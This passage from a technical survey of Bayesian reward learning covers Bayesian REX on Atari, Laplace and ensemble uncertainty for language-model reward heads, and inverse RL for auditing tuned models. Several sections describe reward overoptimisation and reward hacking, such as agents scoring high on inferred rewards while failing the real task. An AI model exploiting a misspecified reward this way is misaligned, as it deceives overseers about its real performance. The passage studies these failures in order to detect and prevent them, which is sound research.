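| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

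The predictions rank A to D correctly, but the no-op policy has the highest predicted mean although it scores nothing. In the demonstrations, better players also survived longer, so a reward function that gives a small reward for every frame fits the rankings well. The no-op policy survives until the emulator times out. Its average reward per frame is about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for D, but it runs for 34 times as many frames.

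The 5th percentile reveals the problem because some sampled reward functions assign an idle frame slightly more than zero reward and others slightly less. Over 100,000 frames, these small differences add up to very large differences in return. If the predicted returns follow a bell curve, about 46% of the sampled reward functions give the no-op policy a negative return.

Much of this disagreement comes from directions that the rankings don't constrain. The 66 labels compare only 12 feature sums, whose differences span at most 11 directions. In at least 53 of the 64 dimensions, only the prior and the fixed length constrain the weights.

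### Adding two demonstrations in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The team evaluated a no-op policy, which never releases the ball, and the agent trained on the most probable w. They then added one game from each to the data, ranking the trained agent's game above the original 12 and the no-op game below them, and ran the sampler again.

| Policy | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after | Real score |
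|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained on most probable w | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| No-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

Before the addition, a cautious developer who chose by the 5th percentile would have preferred the no-op policy to both A and the best policy in the table. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about an agent that scores 400. The developer would have ruled out a successful policy because it was unfamiliar, as with the pot of gold in IRD.

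The two added games corrected both mistakes. Each game adds at most one direction to the 11 that the rankings already covered, but that direction matters for judging the policy that produced the game. The result is weaker evidence of generalisation because the team evaluated the same two policies that supplied the games.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

The 5th percentile detects a bad policy only if some of the sampled reward functions give it a low return. In Seaquest, the no-op policy had a predicted mean of 2,472 and a 5th percentile of 843, compared with 56 and 25 for policy D, even though the no-op policy actually scored 0 and D scored 888. The predicted mean was about 0.025 per frame for both, so the inferred reward depended almost entirely on survival. Adding one recording of the no-op policy, ranked last, lowered its predicted mean to −322.

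A policy optimised against the inferred reward can get misleadingly high returns under the sampled reward functions in the same way. Two Beam Rider agents, one trained on the real score and the other on the most probable w, were compared over the first 2,000 frames of play. The agent trained on w had nearly twice the predicted mean (68 against 37) and nearly twice the 5th percentile (38 against 20), but less than a third of the real score (649 against 2,135). This is reward overoptimisation, and the posterior did not indicate it. All the samples use the same frozen features, so they can share any error that those features cause.

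Brown and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five separately trained T-REX networks. In every game, it gave the no-op policy the lowest mean. But in Breakout and Seaquest, it ranked A, the weakest of the four partly trained agents, above the other three, so neither method was reliable in all five games.

Longer games also raised the predictions for human players. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 but lasted 938 frames. Bayesian REX predicted a higher return for this player than for one who scored 315 in 728 frames. Using only the first 600 frames of each game ranked the two players correctly.

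### Applying the method to language models

The procedure works for a reward head with few changes. Once the reward model is frozen, the sampler needs only the stored feature difference for each comparison, so proposals require no planning or text generation. Averaging the hidden states of a language model's responses is enough to evaluate it under every sampled w.

Two things would be easier with language models. A reward head computes the reward from one hidden state per response instead of adding up rewards over tokens, so a long answer doesn't automatically multiply a small error as a long game does. Also, 66 comparisons on separate prompts can cover 66 directions instead of 11.

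The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle. With 62,000 pairs and 4,096 weights, computing the likelihood of one proposal takes about 254 million multiplications. A modern GPU can do this in around a millisecond, but the random walk needs many steps. The steps must be small enough for the direction that the data determine most precisely. If another direction is 100 times as uncertain, crossing it takes about 10,000 such steps, and this number also grows in proportion to the number of weights. This is one reason to use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the walk with a Gaussian.

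Good features are also harder to learn for language models than for Atari games. Each Atari network learned 64 features from recordings of a single game, and some versions still failed. A language model's hidden state has to represent what people care about in medical advice, poetry and code. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.

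Atari games have a known score, which the team used to rank the demonstrations without error and to discover that policies with high predicted returns were worthless. For language models, as *PILAF* (2025) points out, the true reward for human values is inaccessible, and developers have only labels from people who often disagree. They can use a gold reward model for experiments, as Gao and colleagues did, but that is also a learned proxy. A ship that never moves is easy to recognise as a failure, but raters, as well as the reward model, may give a high score to a long and persuasive wrong answer.

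## Approximating the posterior over reward weights in language models

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature at the peak, so it needs no random walk. For a linear head on a frozen network, this takes one convex optimisation to find the peak and one matrix to describe the curvature.

### Fitting a Gaussian at the peak

Take N comparisons with feature differences u_i and a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

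ℓ(w) = Σ log σ(w·u_i) − (λ/2)‖w‖².

Let ŵ be its peak, and let p_i = σ(ŵ·u_i) be the probability that ŵ gives to the i-th recorded choice. The gradient is zero at the peak, so

λŵ = Σ (1 − p_i) u_i.

The optimum is therefore a weighted sum of the feature differences, in which the choices that ŵ predicts worst get the most weight. Close to the peak,

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ℓ. Since the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), it equals

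H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) u_i u_iᵀ + λI.

Here u uᵀ is the outer product, a square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is u_j u_k, and I is the identity matrix. Exponentiating the quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. For a new pair with feature difference u, the margin has mean ŵ·u and standard deviation √(uᵀH⁻¹u).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the head assigns a choice a probability of 50%, but only about 0.01 when it assigns 99%, so a comparison of the second kind hardly narrows the posterior.

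### The three comparisons again

With a standard Gaussian prior (λ = 1), the optimum for the three-comparison example is ŵ = (0.549, 0.505).

| Feature difference u | Margin | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.60 | 0.832 | 0.140 |
| (1, −1) | 0.04 | 0.511 | 0.250 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.97 | 0.724 | 0.200 |

Adding up the outer products and the prior gives a Hessian with diagonal entries of 2.01 and 3.19 and off-diagonal entries of −0.57. Inverting it gives variances of 0.525 and 0.331 for the two weights and a covariance of 0.094.

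The feature difference between responses A and B is (1, −2), and the cone of consistent weights did not determine which has the higher reward. The margin now has a mean of 0.549 − 2 × 0.505 = −0.46. Its variance is 0.525 + 4 × 0.331 − 4 × 0.094 = 1.47, so the standard deviation is 1.21, compared with 2.24 under the prior alone. Under a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation, the probability that the margin is above zero, and so that A has the higher reward, is 0.35.

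The probability that the next rater picks A is different, at about 0.41, because raters sometimes choose the response with the lower reward. *RewardUQ* gives a standard formula that splits the variance of such a choice into the variance of the preference probability across plausible weights and the average variance of the choice once the weights are known. Here the first is about a fifth of the total, and more comparisons could remove it. The rest is noise in the raters' choices.

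One feature and one comparison, u = 1, are enough to test the Gaussian approximation. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the Laplace approximation gives a 33% probability that the weight is negative, and the exact figure is 32%. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it gives 24%, but the exact figure is about 5%. With the wider prior, the true posterior is lopsided because the choice is strong evidence against large negative weights but fits all large positive ones equally well. A symmetric Gaussian can't match that shape. Thousands of comparisons along a direction make the posterior close to Gaussian there, so the approximation is least accurate along the directions that few comparisons cover, where the uncertainty matters most.

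### Why the method stops at the head

For a head with 4,096 weights, H has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Building it from 62,000 comparisons takes about a trillion multiplications, as many as evaluating 4,096 proposals in the random walk. Hahami and colleagues point out that each new response then needs only one pass through the network and one matrix-vector product.

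The Hessian over all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing it would take 256 exabytes, and inverting it would require further computation. Researchers therefore usually restrict the method to the head, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) does with a head of about 512 parameters.

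Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate option. It keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds an adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices. With rank 16, the thin matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% of the layer's own. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes several methods that infer a posterior over these adapters because inferring a posterior over the full network is intractable.

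*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA. A single thin adapter matrix has 65,536 weights, so its full Hessian would have 4.3 billion entries. Laplace-LoRA can approximate this Hessian with a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, which together have about 17 million entries. Because the reward isn't linear in the adapter weights, it is usually replaced with its tangent at the optimum. The formula for the standard deviation then uses the gradient of the reward in place of the hidden state and otherwise stays the same. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models for best-of-n sampling.

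The other common methods differ mainly in what they allow to vary. The last two in this table, both from 2026, learn a distribution during training instead of fitting one afterwards.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation on the head | Head weights | All features |
| Ensemble of heads | Head weights | All features |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | Adapters and heads | The original network |
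| Dropout | Which features reach the last layer | All weights |
| Variational in-context reward model | The preference probability of each pair | All weights |
| Bayesian non-negative reward model | Factors in each response and their weights | The rest of the network |

### Ensembles of heads

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons, and the standard deviation of their rewards serves as the uncertainty estimate. The models can share one network to save memory. Banerjee and colleagues put ten heads on Gemma-2B-IT. These heads have 20,480 weights in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes, the same as a single reward model.

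Linear reward heads that differ only in their random starting weights approximate the posterior poorly. With a penalty on ‖w‖², the training loss has a single minimum, so the trained heads differ only if training stops before they reach it.

There are two better ways to make the heads differ. One is to penalise each head's distance from its own random draw from the prior, in place of its distance from zero. *RewardUQ* does something similar by pulling each head towards its starting weights. The other is to give each head a different sample of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member of their ensemble. (They fine-tuned the whole network for each member, starting from the same pretrained weights with a new random head.)

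A short calculation shows that these two methods capture different parts of the uncertainty. Suppose the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and λ = 1. Suppose also that the data add 9 to the curvature in one direction and nothing in another.

| Source of variation between heads | Variance, well-covered direction | Variance, uncovered direction |
|---|---|---|
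| Random draws from the prior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resampled data | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both | 0.10 | 1 |
| Laplace posterior | 0.10 | 1 |

With resampling alone, every head gives the same weight to features that no comparison covers, which is where an optimised policy can do the most damage. Using only random draws understates the uncertainty about all the other features. Combining the two reproduces the posterior, so an ensemble of linear heads can at best estimate what the Laplace approximation computes directly. Ensembles are more useful when the heads are nonlinear.

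Linear heads also can't compensate for poor features. When Banerjee and colleagues put twenty of them on a shared Llama-3.2-1B network, the heads ranked 58.6% of 485 held-out pairs correctly on average. The average loss per head was 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from scoring every response equally.

### Ensembles of adapters, and dropout

Giving each member of the ensemble its own LoRA adapter lets the features vary too, which should capture some of the uncertainty missed when the network is frozen. However, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too similar, since each one learns only a small change to the same network.

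To fix this, they joined the members' adapter matrices into one large matrix. If the members are identical, its rank (the number of independent directions it contains) is no higher than that of a single adapter. They therefore added a term that lowers the loss when the matrix's nuclear norm is large. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values and serves as a smooth stand-in for rank.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) varied the scale of the adapters' random starting weights in eight-member ensembles that classified medical images. As the members became more diverse, calibration first improved and then got worse. How much the members disagree depends partly on this scale, which someone has to tune, just as the posterior in directions the data don't cover depends on λ. Tuning the scale requires held-out data that resemble the responses the policy will eventually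 write, which developers may not have.

Dropout is cheaper still. It trains one model while randomly setting some features to zero, then keeps doing this at test time and measures how much the reward changes from one random mask to the next. For a linear head with dropout rate q, where the surviving features are scaled up to keep the mean unchanged, the variance of the reward is

[q/(1 − q)] Σ w_j² h_j².

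The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula, so a head with given weights gets the same uncertainty whether those weights were fitted to ten comparisons or ten million. A feature that no comparison covers has a weight of zero under the usual penalty, so it adds nothing to the variance, though it would add a lot in the posterior. The version that *RewardUQ* tested is less direct, because it drops features before the layer that predicts tokens and uses DPO's implicit reward. Even so, there is little reason to expect dropout to detect unfamiliar responses.

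### How RewardUQ compared the methods

*RewardUQ* tested four methods under the same conditions: the Laplace approximation on a linear head, an ensemble of 20 small two-layer heads, an ensemble of eight rank-16 adapters, and dropout with 20 masks. The base models were Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models. The adapter ensemble and dropout need more computation, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

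The team tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 training pairs). It then trained the models separately on UltraFeedback, the Skywork preference data (77,000 pairs) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000 pairs), and tested them all on RewardBench.

Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty s, which define an interval from r − βs to r + βs. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. To rank the methods, the team used the score

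CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 60 of those and 5 of its mistakes. It scores 0.58. If it were confident about every pair, it would score 0.40, and if it were never confident, it would score 0.

The team measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the predictions in the group were correct. The second measure makes the same comparison for the upper and lower bounds on the probability, but counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside the bounds. Very wide bounds therefore score perfectly on this measure, so it means little without the ranking score.

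The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that rely on a frozen network did well only with features from Skywork-Reward-V2. On ordinary Qwen3, adapters and dropout did better because they also train the features. *RewardUQ* points out that most earlier studies started from general-purpose models and could have improved their results by choosing a different base model.

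Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an expected calibration error usually below 0.10. One exception was the ensemble of small heads, whose bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The success of the Laplace approximation here is only indirect evidence for the posterior derived above, because the tested version differs from that posterior in three ways. First, the tested version omits the factors p(1 − p), so updating H as new comparisons arrive takes less computation. These factors are never more than 0.25, so without them the approximation treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the three-comparison example, the standard deviation falls from 1.21 to 0.63, and the probability that A is better falls from 0.35 to 0.23.

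Second, the published formulas average the loss when finding ŵ but sum it when computing the Hessian H. If the code does the same, then with 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, ŵ corresponds to a prior variance of about 0.0016, while H corresponds to a prior variance of 100.

Third, comparing separate intervals ignores that errors in the two responses' rewards partly cancel. Suppose A and B in the example have hidden states (3, 1) and (2, 3). Their rewards then have standard deviations of 2.37 and 2.49, which add up to 4.86, four times the standard deviation of the margin. The team used β = 0.5 for the Laplace approximation and β = 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, which may partly offset this. The tested method is probably best seen as a well-tuned heuristic that uses the shape of the posterior.

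*RewardUQ* studied the uncertainty estimates without training any policies, to avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. Its rankings therefore don't show which method would best prevent overoptimisation. RewardBench pairs are also fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new responses with unusually high scores.

A more direct test, possible only when the true reward is known, is whether the reward model makes larger errors where it is more uncertain. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies and correlates the ensemble's variance with its squared error. It proves that this correlation can't exceed 1/√3, or about 0.577, even with perfect Gaussian uncertainty. The error on any one response is random, so a response with high variance often has a small error by chance. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be a good result.

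### A distribution over each preference

For each pair of responses, the variational in-context reward model of Hong and colleagues outputs a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for the probability that raters prefer the first response. It does not infer a distribution over weights. The model's head gives each response a utility and a confidence score. The mean of the Beta distribution is the logistic function σ of the difference in utilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The distribution's concentration τ, which measures how narrow it is, increases with both confidence scores.

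The prompt also contains N example comparisons that show which standard to apply, so changing them can change the model's preferences without retraining. The KL penalty that pulls the predictions towards a uniform distribution has weight λ/N, so it weakens as N grows.

Hong and colleagues prove that if the model could choose the mean and τ freely for each pair, the best τ would be 2 + N/λ. With λ = 0.1, that is 12 for one example and 162 for sixteen. The best τ depends on the number of examples in the prompt, but not on how many training comparisons resembled the pair. Extending their calculation to a pair on which raters disagree gives the same τ. A real network can't fit every pair exactly, so its τ will vary, but it won't necessarily be low for unfamiliar responses, so it shouldn't be read as epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

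The method worked well for steering a reward model. The team trained the model on the Skywork preference data with up to 16 examples per prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs with subtle differences, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. That made it about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which scored 70.2%. The new model's advantage is that examples can change which responses it prefers. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, it did the same on up to 89% of new pairs.

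The team also reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the new model without the KL penalty and 0.10 with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty, not the Beta distribution.

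Finally, the team used the model as the reward for training a small language model on mathematics. The language model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. The lead over Bradley-Terry is 12 problems, which could easily be chance, and accuracy was only 50.2% when the new reward model used λ = 0.5.

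The experiment computed the reward by multiplying the utility by a positive function of the confidence score, a step the paper calls a heuristic. This multiplication makes the undetermined constant for each prompt matter again. Suppose response A has utility 1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, while response B has utility 1.5 and a multiplier of 1. A then has the higher reward, 2 to 1.5. Subtracting 1 from both utilities leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but B now has the higher reward, 0.5 to 0.

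### A head with non-negative factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts a distribution on the weights of the last layer. The model converts each hidden state into 1,024 non-negative factors and multiplies them by 1,024 non-negative weights. Each factor can therefore only raise the reward, so a fault can show up only as the absence of something good. The priors favour values near zero to encourage the model to rely on a few meaningful factors and ignore incidental ones such as length.

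Both the factors and the weights have Weibull distributions, which cover positive numbers and are easy to sample during training. Duan and colleagues intend the spread of the factors to represent noise in people's preferences and the spread of the weights to represent epistemic uncertainty. The parameters of the network that produces the factors are point estimates. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took only 1.3% longer than usual.

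The loss multiplies the KL penalties by 0.00001. This is reasonable for the weights, which all the comparisons share, because the standard variational objective would use 0.000025 when the loss is averaged over 40,000 pairs. But the standard multiplier would be about 1 for the factors, which are specific to each response. The prior therefore has little effect on the factors' distributions, and their spread is hard to interpret as posterior uncertainty.

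With 40,000 training pairs and Gemma-2B-it, the method clearly improved accuracy.

| Test set | Bradley-Terry | Ensemble | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (held-out pairs) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The gain was much smaller when the starting model was already strong. Further training of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with the new head raised its RewardBench score from 93.1% to 93.6%.

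The evidence on length bias is mixed. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. The model still scored the worse response higher in most of these pairs, so the bias remained even after most of the correlation with length was gone.

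Duan and colleagues also trained two language models against their reward model using PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.7% to 62.3% for a second model. But the individual starting scores they list average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5 points come from a reading test and a trivia test, and accuracy on the trivia test rose from 33% to 72%. A jump that large in trivia probably comes more from a change in how the model formats its answers than from new knowledge. For the second model, four of the five other reward models they tried gave a higher average than theirs.

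Human judgements give better support. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the PPO-trained Llama model and the original. They preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%, and rated the rest as ties. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained against an ordinary reward model.

These experiments show that the new head can improve accuracy, but they test all parts of the design together. Non-negativity, sparsity and random sampling during training could each account for the gains even if the posterior is inaccurate. Penalising uncertain rewards also relies on the model making larger errors on responses where its posterior is wider, which the main experiments don't test.

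## Inverse reinforcement learning on language model text

Inverse reinforcement learning can treat the text that a language model produces as demonstrations and look for a reward that would explain it. Reward heads instead learn from choices between responses, and IRD learns from a reward that someone wrote. An auditor could use inverse reinforcement learning on a tuned model whose developer has released neither the reward model nor the preference data.

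### What a tuned model's text contains

If developers tune a model π_E from a baseline π_B using RLHF and reach the exact optimum, then β log(π_E(y | x) / π_B(y | x)) equals the reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, as in DPO. An auditor who knows β and both models' probabilities could therefore compute the reward up to that constant, without having to infer it from text.

In principle, the text alone is enough. Take two responses a and b to the same prompt, one from each model, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a came from the tuned model is

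π_E(a) π_B(b) / [π_E(a) π_B(b) + π_E(b) π_B(a)] = σ((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with every reward divided by β. So if the tuned model's response is always marked as preferred, a flexible enough reward model trained on enough of these pairs would recover r/β up to a constant for each prompt.

Real training stops before reaching the optimum and has side effects. If PPO happens to make responses shorter, the fitted reward will give short responses higher scores even if the original reward didn't. The method recovers whatever distinguishes the two models, which may differ from what the developers rewarded.

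### Recovering a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, used PPO to tune Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. To recover a reward, the team trained a linear head on a frozen network to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

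The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the team measured how often the head correctly classified single comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The main text gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, but the error rates in the appendix imply lower figures on the 500 test comments.

| Model | Toxic comments sorted correctly | Non-toxic comments sorted correctly | Average |
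|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

The two heads make opposite errors mainly because of where zero falls on their scales. Classifying single comments requires a threshold, which margins don't determine. The 70M head gave non-toxic comments an average score of 11.1 and toxic ones 1.1, so a threshold of zero classifies many toxic comments as non-toxic. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported spreads, better thresholds would give accuracies of about 83% and 91%.

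For an audit, it matters more whether the recovered reward matches the one used in training. The 410M head agreed with the true reward's classifier on 72.0% of test comments. Judging by the published breakdown, that classifier was right about 83% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the head, which was 85% accurate, the two would agree on about 73% of comments. The head had therefore learned to recognise toxicity, but there is no sign that it had learned anything specific to the training reward.

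The training data may explain this, because the team seems to have trained the successful heads on 1,500 labelled Jigsaw comments, as stand-ins for perfect demonstrations, and not on text from the tuned models. Heads fitted to demonstrations from poorly tuned models averaged only 50% (70M) and 58% (410M). The clearest success with a model's own text is a toy experiment that compared outputs from before and after tuning, on sentences such as "The manager is horrible". The reported precision and recall imply that the head sorted about 80% of 500 sentences correctly.

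The team then used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that often lead models to write toxic text.

| Training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| RLHF with a reward recovered from poor tuning | 16.51% | 23.60% |

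For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The result for the larger model is not very informative, because even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

The experiment also produced many rewards that fit. The team saved the 70M head after each of 60 epochs, and eight of the saved heads sorted comments about equally well but gave them quite different scores. Some mostly penalised toxic text, and others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The paper suggests choosing among these heads or averaging them. But all eight come from successive stages of one training run, so the differences between them don't measure how uncertain the reward is.

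### A posterior over a model's objectives

*The Alignment Auditor*, from several of the same researchers, infers a posterior over reward functions instead. It covers seven models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, the baseline model and a version tuned with PPO against a toxicity classifier each write about 20 tokens, and the two texts form a pair. The features are the model's hidden states averaged over the text, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation 1 on the training data.

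The model uses a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a Gaussian prior on the weights. The team approximates the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights. They fit this approximation by maximising the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior.

The inferred reward ranked the tuned model's text above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a helpfulness reward on HH-RLHF prompts, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. The 75.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the reported Brier score of 0.053. This calibration measure is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and each wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.25 to the sum. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score can't be below 0.062, so the two figures must come from different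 sets of probabilities.

Ignoring correlations causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the more accurate response is always longer by the same amount. A thousand such pairs determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, whose standard deviation stays at 1.4. A mean-field Gaussian can't represent this combination. Its best fit shrinks both variances to about 1/106 of the prior's and gives the difference a standard deviation of only 0.14. An auditor who relied on this approximation would miss that the data leave the difference undetermined.

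### Five rounds of evidence

The team split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They tracked the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a mean-field Gaussian is the sum of the weights' log variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The paper calls this a dramatic reduction in the volume of possible rewards.

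The change is spread over 2,048 weights, so each weight's variance fell by only about 29% on average, and its standard deviation by about 16%. This measure can also mislead when the models being compared have different numbers of weights. The paper presents the lower value for Llama-3.1-8B (−1,285) as a sign that larger models have more identifiable rewards, but that model has twice as many weights, and its average per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

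Posterior contraction is also weak evidence that the inferred reward is right, because comparisons narrow the posterior most when the predicted probability is near 50%. If the labels were coin flips, every prediction would be near 50%, and the posterior would shrink faster than it does with informative labels. Dividing the data into five rounds adds no information, because exact inference would give the same posterior from a single pass over all the data.

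Accuracy on pairs was about the same with one round (76.0%) as with five (75.2%), although the paper also reports that it rose from round to round in the five-round run. The reward did get better at sorting single texts, as the chance that it scored a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one rose from 79.5% to 83.2%.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

To test the uncertainty estimates, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the variance of the reward could identify the resulting texts. Ranking by variance placed an altered text above an unaltered one 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–71% for the posterior-mean reward and 55–58% for the toxicity classifier, which was little better than chance.

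The variance also correlated at 0.989 with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's features lie from the training average, adjusted for their spread and correlations. For a mean-field posterior, the variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight. On standardised features, this sum is a squared distance from the training average, so the two measures would correlate strongly even if the labels were random. The correlation therefore doesn't confirm, as the paper claims, that the variance shows when the reward is unreliable. The variance is still useful for flagging strange inputs, but a plain distance might have worked as well, and the paper doesn't compare the two on the keyword test.

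### Training on the inferred reward

The most informative test retuned the baseline with the posterior-mean reward in place of the toxicity classifier. With the reward from round 1, Llama-3.2-1B learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity, averaged over five runs, fell about as much as with the true reward.

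PPO produced responses unlike those of either original model, and the round-1 reward was wrong on them. The paper attributes the later success to the narrower posterior. But PPO used only the posterior mean, so the narrowing can't have helped directly, and the extra data must have improved the mean.

### Assigning reward to each token

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to human preference data. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), treats each token as an action and assigns it a reward.

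The language model supplies a Q-value for each possible next token, which determines the token's probability by the same formula as in Bayesian IRL. A second head outputs a mean and standard deviation for the reward of each token. A token's reward should be close to its Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the token that follows, which links the two heads. If three successive tokens have Q-values of 5, 4 and 1 and there is no discounting, the first token's reward should be about 1 and the second's about 3.

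Training on demonstrations raises the probability of the demonstrated text, keeps the reward distribution close to a prior, and penalises violations of this link. Training on preference pairs also lowers the probability of the rejected response and pushes the chosen response's last-token reward above that of the rejected response.

This gives every token a definite reward, but potential shaping is still possible. Adding c(s) to the Q-values of all tokens that could follow a text s leaves their probabilities unchanged but changes the reward by c(s) − γc(s′), where s′ is the text one token later. In AVA, the formula for Q and the prior determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

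Cai and colleagues trained small reward models from GPT-2 and BART on three datasets. The improvement of their IRL method, AVA, over Bradley-Terry ranged from 0.3 points (GPT-2 on harmlessness, 70.0% to 70.3%) to 7.3 points (BART on helpfulness, 67.6% to 74.8%). In the BART case, an earlier method that weights tokens by attention but uses no IRL reached 72.4%. Even a version of AVA that saw only the chosen responses beat Bradley-Terry in five of six settings.

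It is unclear which component helps. In the ablation table, removing the attention weights and removing the last-token term give identical accuracies in five of six columns, which looks like a copying error. The better accuracy made little difference to the final policies. When the team tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with PPO, the AVA version beat the Bradley-Terry version on 1.8% of helpfulness prompts, lost on 1.0% and tied on the rest. PPO used only the mean rewards, so these results don't test the inferred standard deviations.

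### Probes of a model's own choices

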